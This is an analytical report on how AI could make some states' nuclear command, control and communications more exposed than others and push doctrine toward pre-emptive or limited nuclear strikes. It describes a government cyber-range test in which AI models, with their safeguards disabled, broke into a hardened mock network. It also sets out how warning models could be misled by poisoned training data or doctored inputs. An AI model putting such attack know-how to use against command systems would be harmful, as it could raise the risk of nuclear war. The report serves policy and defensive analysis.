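# Unequal AI Threats to Nuclear Command Systems and the Pull Toward Pre-emptive or Limited Nuclear Strikes

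## Nuclear command, first strikes and doctrine

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, sensors, networks and procedures a state uses to detect a nuclear attack, decide how to respond and send orders to its nuclear forces. Deterrence, which means preventing an attack by threatening unacceptable retaliation, depends on NC3 as much as on the weapons. Submarines and missiles that never receive an order cannot retaliate, so a rival that could disable the command system could gain much of what it would gain by destroying the forces.

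Nine states hold nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Their command systems differ widely in size, age and redundancy. Some analysts fear that artificial intelligence (AI) will make some of these systems easier to attack and others easier to protect. This gap, they fear, could push governments toward striking first or using a few nuclear weapons early in a war.

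### The parts of a command system

Far more is public about the American nuclear command system than about any other. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) divides the system into sensors, command posts, communication links and the forces that receive the orders. The system has more than 250 components, which the armed services added programme by programme over decades. The Pentagon assigns it five jobs: monitoring the situation, planning, supporting decisions, directing the forces, and keeping those forces trained and ready.

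A nuclear command system must always carry out the president's launch order and never let a weapon go off without one, and these requirements conflict. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) divides the relevant measures into positive controls, which ensure that an authorised launch happens, and negative controls, which prevent an unauthorised or accidental one. Positive controls include mobile command posts and bombers on airborne alert. Negative controls include coded locks, the rule that two people must act together, and the storage of warheads apart from their missiles. A government that fears for its command system has reason to add positive controls, some of which weaken the negative ones.

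Most American NC3 systems also serve conventional forces, an overlap analysts call entanglement. Early-warning satellites, for instance, detect both nuclear and non-nuclear missile launches, so an enemy who blinded them to win a conventional battle could appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.

### One warning and one launch order

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about thirty minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the American coast might take half that. *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process* (Blair, 2019) sets out, minute by minute, how the United States would respond.

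Infrared satellites detect the heat of the rockets within about a minute and send the data to NORAD, the joint US–Canadian warning command; Strategic Command (STRATCOM), which runs the nuclear forces; and the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon. By the fourth minute, the warning teams must report whether they have no, medium or high confidence that an attack is under way. If their confidence is medium or high, the president joins an emergency conference before the ninth minute. The head of STRATCOM then has about sixty seconds to describe the threat and the possible responses.

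Ground radars do not detect the missiles until between the tenth and fifteenth minutes. Their report completes what the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) calls "dual phenomenology": two independent sources, working on different physical principles, so that a fault in one kind of sensor is not mistaken for an attack. Saltini and colleagues treat agreement between two sensor systems as a condition for any alert. But by Blair's timings, the president is already deliberating in the conference before the radars report, and waiting for them would use up some of the little time available to decide. Knight-Boyle (2025), in *All the King's Weapons*, likewise allows that a president might order a launch before the ground systems can supply more information.

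Estimates of the time left to decide vary. In a separate brief on launch authority, the Congressional Research Service cites estimates of less than ten minutes. Blair's timeline leaves about seven, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit group that works on nuclear risks, puts it at two or three at best. The estimates seem to differ mainly in how much of the half hour they allot to confirming that the attack is real. For comparison, when a Hawaiian emergency agency sent out a false missile alert in 2018, it took 38 minutes to send a correction to people's phones, long enough for an intercontinental missile to land. The military's own sensors had shown no attack.

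Only the US president can order a nuclear strike. Advisers may object, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order. Officers must, however, refuse an illegal order. A military aide carries a briefcase, called the "football", containing a short list of prepared strikes. To give the order, the president reads out a code from a card called the "biscuit". The code proves the president's identity but does not unlock any weapons. The Pentagon's command centre then turns the order into an Emergency Action Message of about 150 characters, containing the chosen plan, the launch time, authentication codes and the codes that unlock the weapons.

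On Blair's schedule, that message goes out between minutes 18 and 20. Crews check it against sealed codes in their safes. Five two-person crews oversee each squadron of fifty land-based missiles, and the "votes" of two crews are enough to launch, so a few refusals would not prevent it. The missiles leave their silos between minutes 22 and 27, and the first Russian warheads land between minutes 27 and 30. A five-minute delay at any step would leave some missiles still in their silos when the warheads land. American submarines, which nobody expects the attackers to find, start firing only at minute 35 or later, and bombers reach their firing points after eight hours or more.

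Backups cover much of this path. If the Pentagon centre fails, an alternate centre, an airborne command post or STRATCOM's headquarters can send the message, and another type of aircraft can relay orders to submarines or launch the land-based missiles itself. Cortino and Murphy note that experts still question how well these links would survive in practice. The national leadership is the hardest element to replace. In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study that Congress required, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) regard an attack aimed at that leadership as the most worrying threat to decision time. India and Pakistan have less infrastructure than the United States and keep their command hubs closer to their political centres, so Saltini and colleagues raise the possibility of single points of failure. A failure can also transmit a false order, as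 in an exercise Blair knew of in which STRATCOM mistakenly sent on a practice launch order as a real one.

### First strikes, second strikes and limited use

A state has a second-strike capability if it can absorb a nuclear attack and still inflict unacceptable damage in return. This requires surviving weapons, a surviving person with authority to use them, and a working link between the two. Counterforce attacks target an opponent's nuclear forces or their command rather than cities. A disarming strike is a counterforce attack on a scale meant to leave the opponent unable to retaliate effectively. Decapitation is an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who can order nuclear use. A handful of people and links may be easier to reach than hundreds of launchers, which makes decapitation attractive to planners and frightening to the other side.

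Crisis stability exists when neither side gains by using nuclear weapons first, even in a severe crisis. It breaks down when one government thinks war is probably coming and that striking second would be worse than striking first, even if neither side wants war.

A first strike can be pre-emptive or preventive. A pre-emptive strike hits an enemy whose own attack seems imminent. A preventive strike is meant to stop a more distant threat, such as a rival whose surveillance may be able to find one's missile launchers in five years. A government can be wrong in either case, by misreading a crisis or by relying on a bad forecast. Officials have a strong incentive to describe a preventive attack publicly as pre-emptive.

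Under launch on warning, a state fires after its sensors report incoming missiles but before they land; US officials often call this "launch under attack". This is retaliation if the warning is true, but if it is false, the state has started a nuclear war while believing it was retaliating. The alternative is to "ride out" the attack and reply with whatever survives. Dumbacher notes in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that American policy permits this, and that it allows time to find out what has happened but means accepting nuclear explosions on American soil.

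Chambers and colleagues think the option of prompt nuclear use is worth keeping because it could help in three situations: restoring deterrence after an enemy has used nuclear weapons, reducing the enemy's forces before it fires them, and using one's own forces before the enemy destroys them or disables their command. In the third situation, doubt about NC3 is a reason to launch quickly. They therefore also recommend making forces and command more survivable, so that perceived weakness doesn't tempt an enemy into a disarming strike or push a president to launch.

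Limited nuclear use means firing one or a few weapons for a bounded military or political aim while holding back most of the arsenal. In *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (2025), Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer of SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, mention two such aims: halting a major conventional offensive, and pressing an adversary to end a war before that adversary wins. Holding weapons back also requires a working command system, because someone has to control the remaining weapons, judge the enemy's reaction and order the strikes to stop.

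### Where doctrine is found

Doctrine is the set of principles on when and how a state would use nuclear weapons. Outsiders usually look for it in public declarations, such as a promise never to use nuclear weapons first. The United States makes no such promise; it says it would consider nuclear use only in "extreme circumstances" to defend its vital interests or those of its allies and partners. Planners work from employment guidance, which sets out what the weapons are for. In the United States, the president signs a classified guidance document, the defence secretary and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff turn it into more detailed orders, and planners match weapons to targets to produce the strike options carried in the president's briefcase, the "football". Congress receives an unclassified description of the guidance. Force posture, the physical side of doctrine, covers which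 weapons a state builds, where it keeps them, how quickly they can fire and who holds the codes.

A government can change any one of these without changing the others. In 2022 the Biden administration stated that American forces could withstand an initial attack and that presidents need not rely on launch under attack, but it kept its silo-based missiles ready to launch within minutes. Pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders advance authority to use nuclear weapons under set conditions, is another example. Knight-Boyle dates the end of the last formal American grant, to the commander of NORAD, to about 1992. The Pentagon did not finish fitting coded controls to its submarine missiles until about five years later, in 1997, and until then crews who had lost contact with the leadership retained some physical ability to launch. Foreign intelligence services can read declarations, see part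 of the posture and usually have to guess at the guidance, so they may miss a real change or respond to one that never took place.

A frightened government might adopt what the *Introduction* to a *Texas National Security Review* roundtable on emerging technologies calls a "lean forward" posture. This could include heavier reliance on nuclear weapons, lower thresholds for using them, launch on warning, more emphasis on pre-emption in both procurement and war plans, and pre-delegation. Launch on warning protects missiles that might not survive the first hour of an attack, but it makes a false alarm more dangerous. Pre-delegation protects against decapitation, though more people can then decide to launch. Lowering the threshold for use is partly a threat, meant to deter an enemy from interfering with the command system.

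A 1968 history from Strategic Air Command, the Air Force's nuclear bomber and missile command, offers a partial precedent. The history, reproduced by the National Security Archive (2019), suggests firing on warning as the best military answer to a new vulnerability, Soviet submarine missiles that might strike American silos. Launch on warning and launch under attack entered the war plan and the official employment policy under Presidents Carter and Reagan, a decade or more after officers proposed the idea. The 1968 worry was about silos, though, so the episode is weaker evidence of how governments react when command itself looks weak.

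### The argument as a chain

The claim that AI could pull states toward early nuclear use has six steps:

1. AI changes how easily an enemy can attack a nuclear command system, or how easily its owner can protect it.
2. The change is unequal, so that one state's system becomes more exposed than its rival's. This is asymmetric vulnerability.
3. Governments perceive the inequality.
4. Striking first, or using a few weapons early, comes to look better than waiting.
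5. Governments rewrite doctrine to allow it.
6. The adoption of AI speeds up steps 3 to 5.

Any of the steps can fail, so the whole chain can be unlikely even if each step is plausible. If, for illustration, each of the first five steps had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given the ones before it, all five would hold about one time in six. The steps are also not strictly sequential. Governments act on what they believe, so a mistaken belief in step 3 could set off the later steps even if nobody's exposure had changed. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, argues that the mere perception that a state is bringing AI into its nuclear command could be destabilising. Conversely, a real weakness does not change doctrine if nobody notices it.

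At the start of the chain, AI may help defenders as much as attackers. Saltini and colleagues expect AI to route messages around damage and interference faster than people can, and the *Texas National Security Review* roundtable lists better network security as one of the stabilising effects of new technology. If both rivals gained equally, the second step in the chain would be wrong even if the first were right.

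Going from perceived weakness to early nuclear use is a large step. A government can know that its command system is more exposed than its adversary's and still prefer to wait, because it has submarines at sea or because using nuclear weapons first would bring on the retaliation it fears. It can also spend money on backups without changing its doctrine. Contrary to step 5, American presidents withdrew pre-delegation over the course of the Cold War, as officials came to think that its risks outweighed its benefits. Knight-Boyle credits better warning and communications with making the withdrawal possible.

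Experts disagreed in 2025 about how far nuclear states had adopted AI in NC3. In July, Saltini and colleagues thought it highly likely that the United States was already integrating advanced AI into NC3. In September, Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, though he thought it would almost certainly enter adjacent intelligence and conventional networks. Dumbacher described most American upgrades as a move from analogue to digital equipment, with AI most likely to be used in planning, intelligence and early warning. AI's effect on the pace of doctrinal change would depend on how it was used. For example, a tool that confirmed or dismissed a warning several minutes sooner would give a president more time to think and weaken the case for launching early.

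## How AI could help attack or protect nuclear command systems

To disable a nuclear command system, an attacker has to get into it and do serious damage at the right time, because a system that recovers within the hour can still send a launch order. AI helps with some of these tasks far more than others. It has become very good at finding software weaknesses, but it cannot bring an antenna within range of a radio link or dig up a cable inside a guarded base. Its benefits to defenders vary just as much from task to task.

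### Software flaws

Nearly all software contains errors that let an outsider do things its designers never intended. An attacker who used them to take over computers in a warning centre or command post could delay a report, block an order or shut the machines down just before a strike. Finding a usable flaw and building an attack around it can take experts weeks or months, which limits how many targets a state can prepare to attack. AI raises that limit. In *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects attackers to work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale, with much the same goals as before.

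The clearest public measurement comes from *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), published by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. It reports results from AISI's hardest cyber range, a mock network for trying out attacks. The range, called Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate corporate, management and research sections. AISI asked OpenAI's models to gain administrator control of the research section, without giving them further guidance or planting a route for them to find.

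Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. To get past the hardened services, the models devised experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. AISI first saw a model finish a much easier company network in April, in 3 of 10 attempts.

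Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes conditions that favoured the attacker. AISI had disabled the models' safeguards. Automated protection software was running, but no security team, human or AI, watched the network or responded. One Windows feature that protects passwords was off for technical reasons, and the machines lacked the latest patches. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal services directly, so they effectively started inside the network, though without a login.

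Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, cautioned that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, or that a model could evade a capable security team. But he said the mock network may be more secure than many real ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

Getting inside a nuclear command network is probably the hardest part of attacking it, and AISI's test mostly did not cover it. Jacquelyn Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, ranks command posts among the most difficult cyber targets. An attacker would need physical access to fibre-optic cable on the defender's own soil, or would have to intercept encrypted radio or satellite signals from within line of sight. Large models also run on data-centre hardware, so a model directing an attack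 inside an isolated network would need a channel in and out of it, which isolation is meant to prevent.

Zero Energy probably resembles a defence contractor more than a launch network, but contractors build and maintain the parts of nuclear systems. Schneider thinks the most dangerous cyberattack on the weapons themselves would come through the supply chain, in components such as semiconductors. A state with lasting access to a flaw in many of its rival's weapons might feel confident enough to strike first. Such an operation takes years of planning. AI could speed up breaking into suppliers and studying their designs, but the attacker would still have to wait for technicians to install the compromised part.

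Performance on real software and hardware also remains uneven. In the tests described in Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 per cent of the "Hard" challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither model solved any in the top category, "Elite".

Old equipment offers some protection because analogue hardware gives a remote attacker little to exploit. But old equipment can be impossible to scan, patch or monitor, and the NCSC tells companies to replace internet-facing systems with these problems or take them offline.

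Defenders can use the same models to search their own code for flaws. They have the source code and the network plans, and they can rehearse an attack on an exact copy of the system, which the enemy usually lacks. *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (Scharre and Depp, 2026) mentions cybersecurity as an area where AI is already entering American NC3. However, defenders will probably find flaws faster than they can fix them. The NCSC advises companies to patch flaws within hours, but engineers responsible for launch systems can hardly change software that fast because they must test each change first. During testing, the system still has a known flaw that an attacker's model may also have found.

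Access to these tools will probably spread. Haigh expects open models, which anyone can download and run, to reach Astra's level of cyber skill in 2027.

### Corrupted data and models

An attacker could also leave the command system running and feed it false information. Operators might then see nonexistent missiles or miss real ones. AI makes forged sensor readings, voices and written reports easier to produce and more convincing. If the defender uses AI to interpret warnings, the attacker can target that model by tampering with its training data or by making small changes to its inputs that lead it to the wrong answer.

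Schneider considers attacks on data both more likely and more dangerous than attacks that disable equipment. Altering one satellite's readings would achieve little, because software that compares many sensors can discard readings that don't match the rest. The weak points are the centres that combine the data. Operators there depend on algorithms they may not fully understand, and they might distrust everything on their screens after discovering a few manipulated entries. Schneider fears that this confusion could lead to accidental nuclear use if forces were already on alert and commanders in the field already had authority to fire.

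Confused operators might just as easily wait. Schneider notes that people have so far reacted to nuclear false alarms with great caution, especially when the alarms stemmed from cyber weaknesses. That caution helps if the attacker has faked a missile launch, but it uses up minutes the defender needs if the attacker has hidden a real one.

Requiring satellites and radars to agree is a strong barrier to forgery, because a forger would have to deceive both and make the two false tracks match. Human judgement is another barrier. Agahi (2026) points out in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* that deciding whether a launch is a genuine threat requires understanding the political and military situation, which AI systems may lack.

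AI can also make warnings more reliable. Agahi describes software that Northrop Grumman, a defence company, was developing for the US Space Force in 2024 to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to estimate whether it is a missile. Other programs could compare the heat of a suspected launch with records of earlier launches, or recognise the strange readings of a failing sensor. Technical failures have caused several nuclear false alarms, so detecting faulty equipment would address a known problem. Training a program to recognise a real attack is harder because nobody has recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Developers have to rely on test launches and simulations, and an enemy's attack may resemble neither.

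Combining data from many sensors, known as sensor fusion, helps operators spot a reading that conflicts with the rest. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU), which buys commercial technology for the armed forces, asked companies for software that does this. DIU's *Space Threat Intelligence Synthesis Engine* calls for a system that merges video, satellite images, radar and classified reports and displays the result within five seconds, ideally two. Each output should carry a confidence score and a record of where its data came from, which would help an analyst trace a suspicious alert.

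However, fusing sensor data can undermine the two-sensor check. Satellites and radars provide independent evidence only if nothing can alter both. If one program merges their data and officers see only the merged picture, a single error or intrusion could produce what looks like agreement between two sources. Having separate teams monitor the raw feeds would avoid this but slow the assessment somewhat.

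### Satellites and communications

An attacker could blind early warning by interfering with satellites, or stop orders from reaching the forces by interfering with communications. AI might help the attacker pick out important signals from a crowded spectrum, adjust jamming as the defender changes frequency, and coordinate attacks on several links at once. In August 2026 Admiral Richard Correll, head of Strategic Command, warned that AI could strengthen adversaries' cyberattacks and speed up their targeting, leaving less time for decisions. Eurasia Review's *USSTRATCOM Commander* reports that he also listed anti-satellite weapons and growing conflict over the radio spectrum as threats.

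How hard a link is to attack depends mostly on physics and geography, and Schneider describes the differences. To interfere with a radio relay, an attacker must be within range and usually has to act in the open, as a jammer does. Satellite links are easier targets for electronic warfare because their ground stations often stay in one place. Cables on home territory are the most secure because tampering requires physical access, but undersea cables are more exposed. Cables also serve only commanders who can reach a connection point.

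Encryption protects the contents of these links, but AI has begun to raise doubts about its security. According to CBS News' *British spy chief warns of AI risks, calls for global agreement*, in early December 2026 the US National Security Agency, which protects secret government communications, called discoveries by leading AI companies, combined with possible advances in quantum computing, a "significant threat" to systems that protect key information. An enemy who could read nuclear traffic would learn a good deal about alert levels and plans. Forging a launch order would take more than breaking the encryption, because American crews compare the codes in each message with sealed copies in their safes.

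Many command links also depend on companies. RAND's *How might future C2 and counter-C2 systems affect strategic stability?*, a study for the British foreign ministry, examines the command and control (C2) of non-nuclear forces, which increasingly relies on commercial satellites, cloud services and undersea cables outside defence ministries' direct control. The study finds that greater connectivity makes command faster but gives attackers more targets, and concludes that current trends are, on balance, potentially destabilising. Where nuclear and conventional forces share networks, as they often do in the United States, some of these vulnerabilities could also affect nuclear command.

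An attacker might instead target a command centre's electricity or cooling. Schneider expects generators and manual backups to keep the disruption short, so such an attack would mainly interest a state that was about to strike. According to IBTimes UK's *US Forces Rehearse Nuclear Crisis Response*, a Pentagon programme announced in September 2026 aims to keep major bases operating through long disruptions to civilian power and supplies, reportedly for at least 90 days.

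AI could help defenders of communications most by rerouting messages around damaged links. An American launch order is so short that one working path to each part of the force may be enough. The president's emergency conference needs a much better connection, so jamming could cut the president off from advice but still let the order through.

### Leaders and mobile command posts

A decapitation strike requires knowing where the leaders are. AI can search satellite images, intercepted signals, camera footage and travel records much faster than human analysts can, looking for patterns such as the vehicles and radio traffic that accompany a head of state. Mobile command posts must communicate to be useful, and their transmissions can reveal their location. Similar methods apply to missile launchers and submarines, but those are targets in the nuclear force itself rather than its command system.

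Global Thunder, Strategic Command's annual nuclear command exercise, provides a small example. In October 2026, public flight-tracking data showed E-6B Mercury aircraft, the Navy's airborne command posts, over the United States. IBTimes UK cautions that the tracks could not establish what each flight was doing. In a war, crews would presumably stop broadcasting their positions, so an enemy would have to find the aircraft by other means.

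An attacker that finds an airborne command post would also need to track it continuously and have a weapon that can follow a moving target, because the aircraft can be more than a hundred kilometres away ten minutes after a satellite photographs it. The attacker would also have to hit the alternate command posts at nearly the same time and be sure that no surviving successor could order a launch. Missing one could bring the retaliation that the attack was meant to prevent.

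Defenders can use AI to study their own leaders' movements and transmissions as an enemy would, then change whatever stands out. They can also use decoys and irregular schedules. But a leader who hides too well may also be out of reach of advisers and warning officers.

### The shape of the network

Schneider mainly argues that earlier writing on cyber operations and nuclear war neglected the structure of the networks involved. Some scholars hold that the ability to hack command systems encourages pre-emption. Others cite studies of past cyber operations, wargames and surveys, in which such operations rarely made crises more violent. Schneider thinks a network's structure helps explain when each view applies.

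A network consists of nodes, such as sensors or command posts, and the links between them. A node with many links is a hub. A dense network like the internet can keep working after random failures remove many of its nodes, but a network with a few large hubs and few paths between them can collapse after losing one or two hubs. Governments still have good reason to build the fragile kind, because it is cheaper, faster and easier to control, and because having few command posts reduces the chance that a rogue officer launches a weapon.

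She combines this contrast with entanglement and distinguishes three routes to nuclear use. A state chooses deliberate use as part of its strategy. Inadvertent use results from a conventional war, for instance when one side mistakes an attack on shared equipment for the start of a nuclear strike. Accidental use happens without anyone deciding to use the weapon.

| | Few large hubs, few paths | Many small nodes, many paths |
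|---|---|---|
| **Shared with conventional forces** | Inadvertent use most likely | Accidental use most likely |
| **Separate from conventional forces** | Deliberate use most likely | Most resilient, but least efficient and most expensive |

An attacker's certainty about the result explains much of the pattern. An attacker is more tempted to strike first if it knows which network it is hitting and expects the damage to spread and last. A separate network with a few hubs meets both conditions. Extra paths and shared equipment make the result harder to predict, which discourages a planned first strike but makes misunderstanding more likely.

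Extra communication paths can matter a great deal, as a simplified calculation shows. Suppose an order can travel over five independent links and an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of cutting each one. All five fail about 3 per cent of the time. If AI raises that chance to 90 per cent, all five fail about 59 per cent of the time. If one routing program controls all five links, the attacker can attack that program instead.

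According to Schneider, modern sensor networks are spread out, so a cyberattack on a single satellite or radar has little effect on them, but the centres that process their data are becoming more concentrated. Command posts are few and vital, which makes them both the most dangerous and the most difficult targets. She doubts that cyber operations will have the catastrophic effects many people fear, and worries more about lost trust in data.

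Schneider's argument rests on network theory and reasoning about incentives, since no war has tested it, and the record of restraint she cites comes largely from cyber operations that did not threaten anyone's nuclear command. AI may also weaken her reassuring claim that varied weapons and links protect a state because developing a separate attack for each is slow and expensive. A model that can work through an unfamiliar network for $168 makes variety less of an obstacle, at least in software. An attacker would still find it difficult to gain physical access and would still be uncertain whether an untested attack would work.

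### People, single points of failure and the offence–defence balance

*Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argues that the risk of any particular use of AI depends on the role of humans, how far the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and how AI affects the balance between offence and defence. These factors apply to AI in conventional forces as well as in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

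Human review reduces risk only if the reviewer can recognise a wrong answer and has time to reject it. On Blair's timeline, American warning officers have little time to question a program's conclusion. Agahi cites a case from conventional war, in which the US military used AI in 2026 to analyse intelligence and identify targets in Iran, greatly shortening the targeting process. A strike on 28 February hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people. Agahi presents it as an example of the danger of relying on AI assessments without properly verifying the intelligence behind them. Human approval is less useful for tasks such as rerouting messages, where requiring an officer to approve each one would slow the system down without preventing many serious mistakes.

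An AI system becomes a single point of failure when the people and equipment around it can no longer do the job without it. For example, a program that combines sensor data may start by helping radar and satellite teams and gradually replace them as budgets shrink, until nobody is left who regularly reads the original data. The danger grows if several states or several parts of one command system use the same underlying model, because one flaw could affect them all.

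The offence–defence balance is whether an advance helps the attacker or the defender more. AISI's test included no active defender, so it covered only the attacker's side. In general, attackers need just one way in and can choose when to use it. Defenders of a nuclear network know its layout, can disconnect parts of it, and have few users to watch, so unusual activity should stand out more than it would in a large company. AI seems to help attackers most in finding software flaws and sifting surveillance data, and defenders most in checking warnings and rerouting messages. CNAS recommends that the United States invest in AI-enabled cyber and space defences, partly to reduce the incentive to attack those systems.

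### AI in nuclear command today

American early-warning systems already use semi-automated technology to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results. Evidence of newer AI in NC3 is thin but accumulating. In March 2026 ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, an interview with two former US officials, described AI as "starting to creep into" nuclear command and early warning. In June Scharre and Depp wrote that nuclear operations were "taking a back seat" while the Pentagon concentrated on AI for planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. In September NTI's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) reported that the integration of AI into nuclear systems was "underway" without safeguards to manage it.

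These accounts are compatible if AI is entering NC3 through supporting tasks such as cybersecurity, as Scharre and Depp's example suggests. It is also unclear which systems count as part of NC3. DIU wants a general tool for tracking missiles and threats in space, with outputs that can go to either human analysts or automated command systems. If warning officers came to rely on it, AI would influence nuclear decisions even if no one had formally added it to NC3.

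The United States is modernising its entire NC3 system, mostly by replacing analogue equipment with digital. AI needs digital data to detect anomalies or reroute messages, so the change makes those defences possible. But it also introduces the kind of software that AI models have become good at attacking. Whether the upgrade helps defenders more than attackers will depend on engineering choices that governments mostly keep secret, such as how many independent communication paths remain and whether operators can still work without the new software.

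In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. The principle covers the decision to launch, but it does not rule out AI in the sensors, networks and intelligence reports a leader would use to make that decision.

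## Why exposure is unequal and hard to know

Better tools for attacking command systems would threaten some nuclear states far more than others. A government can compare its size, geography and equipment with a rival's, but it usually cannot tell whether the rival has already found a way into its network.

### What makes one state more exposed

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016), in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar*, ask whether an attacker can get into a command system, whether the target would notice, and whether it could repair the damage in time. Technical skill helps with all three, so states that are good at breaking into networks also tend to be harder to break into. In 2016 they put the United States, Russia, Israel and Britain in the top tier. They thought China was very active but less refined and easier to penetrate, and placed North Korea last.

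That ranking is a decade old, and AI models that can break into a mock company network for a few hundred dollars may since have narrowed the gap in technical talent. They are less of a substitute for intelligence about a closed military network, or for an agency used to running secret operations for years. Lindsay (2019) thought most nuclear states had some ability to attack command systems, but stressed that remote access and covert control are hard to gain.

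The size of the arsenal affects how much damage a short failure of command can do. An attacker that has disabled a command system must still destroy the weapons before their owner recovers, and thirty launchers are easier to destroy than a thousand. Relying on one type of delivery system also increases exposure. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider gives the example of a state that relies only on aircraft, which could lose its whole force to one attack on the systems those aircraft use to navigate or receive orders.

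The closer a state is to enemy missiles, the shorter a disruption has to be to put it in danger. A ten-minute outage uses up a third of a state's warning time if the missiles need thirty minutes to arrive, and all of it if they need ten. India and Pakistan share a border, so both have very little warning time. Geography can also favour one side. In late 1983 the United States began placing Pershing II missiles in Western Europe, and their short flight time threatened Soviet nuclear command with decapitation, according to Schaefer, Jones and Fischer in *Forecasting Nuclear War*, a collection of East German intelligence documents with commentary.

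For most of the nuclear age, missile warning depended on a few satellites, and losing them would have been devastating. States with only a few sensors are still in that position. Satellites also guide weapons, and the weapons that steer by GPS, or by its Chinese and Russian equivalents, all depend on the same signals. Weapons that navigate with on-board instruments avoid this weakness but are somewhat less precise.

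Centralised authority gives an attacker fewer people and places to reach. Early command systems had a single hub connected by telephone lines and short-range radio, and the established nuclear states later added airborne and dispersed command posts. Newer nuclear states have had less time and money to do so.

Older equipment is harder to hack but has other weaknesses. In 1979 a task group at Strategic Air Command called American warning and communications systems "fragile" and open to jamming, sabotage and the electromagnetic pulse of a nuclear explosion. Two years later Pentagon officials reported that they could not guarantee that the national leadership would survive an attack and stay in contact with the forces. Faulty components and a training tape loaded by mistake also produced false warnings at NORAD. Gartzke and Lindsay infer that an attacker could in principle cause such false warnings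 deliberately, though they add that NORAD caught its errors.

Exposure also depends on who the rival is. Gartzke and Lindsay expect deterrence to hold best between two strong states, such as the United States and Russia, and slightly less well between India and Pakistan, where each side may see openings that it lacks the skill to use. They consider pairs in which one side is much stronger the most dangerous, and give the United States and North Korea as an example. They also worry about the United States and China. Their rankings cover only the effect of cyber operations and leave out domestic politics and the balance of nuclear forces, which could easily matter more in a real crisis.

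### The dependence paradox

The state with the most advanced AI may also give its opponents the most to attack. AI can keep a warning network useful when some sensors fail, but it does this by combining the network's data in large processing centres. Schneider points out that moving to cloud storage can put a country's entire store of nuclear information in a few places, which makes those places attractive targets.

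A weaker state could exploit this without matching the leader's AI. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, expect AI-enabled conventional weapons to give technologically limited states, including some without nuclear weapons, new ways to disrupt an adversary's systems. They also warn that corrupted training data could skew a decision-support model's advice.

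Still, having more to lose does not necessarily make a state easier to defeat. A poorer state without warning satellites already lacks the warning they provide, so an attack on a more advanced rival's satellites would push that rival toward the poorer state's normal position. The rival would be worse off than the poorer state only if its officers had forgotten how to work without the satellites, or if it had scrapped its older alternatives. The United States has airborne command posts and spare communication links partly to avoid being left without alternatives.

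The leader's skill may also deter attackers. Gartzke and Lindsay expected most states to avoid attacking American nuclear command because of the country's reputation in cyber operations. If dependence did make the leader as exposed as its rivals, there would be less reason to expect one side to feel uniquely threatened. But each government knows its own faults better than its rival's, so each could conclude that it was the weaker side.

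### Why attackers keep quiet

Nuclear deterrence benefits from some openness. Soviet leaders paraded missiles through Red Square and let American satellites photograph their bases. They lost little, because knowing about a missile does not make it much easier to stop. When both sides can see roughly what a war would do to them, they have good reason to settle.

Secret access to a command system, by contrast, is hard to use as a threat. A description detailed enough to convince the target would also let it close the gap, while a vague threat would sound like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment, took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and engineers patched the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery. An attacker inside a nuclear command system therefore knows it has an advantage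 but cannot use it to persuade, and the target, unaware of the breach, goes on bargaining as if its deterrent still worked.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how this could lead to war. Suppose states A and B are disputing something worth 100 points to each, and each expects a nuclear war to do it 1,000 points of damage. If A thinks it has an even chance of winning, fighting is worth 50 − 1,000 = −950 points to A, so it would accept almost any settlement instead.

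A then secretly gains the ability to block B's launch orders. A now puts its chance of winning at 95 per cent and its losses at 10 points, so fighting is worth 95 − 10 = 85. B still believes the old figures and offers A 40 points, confident that A will accept, but A refuses. B would have given up 85 points or more to avoid a nuclear war, but A cannot explain its refusal without losing its advantage.

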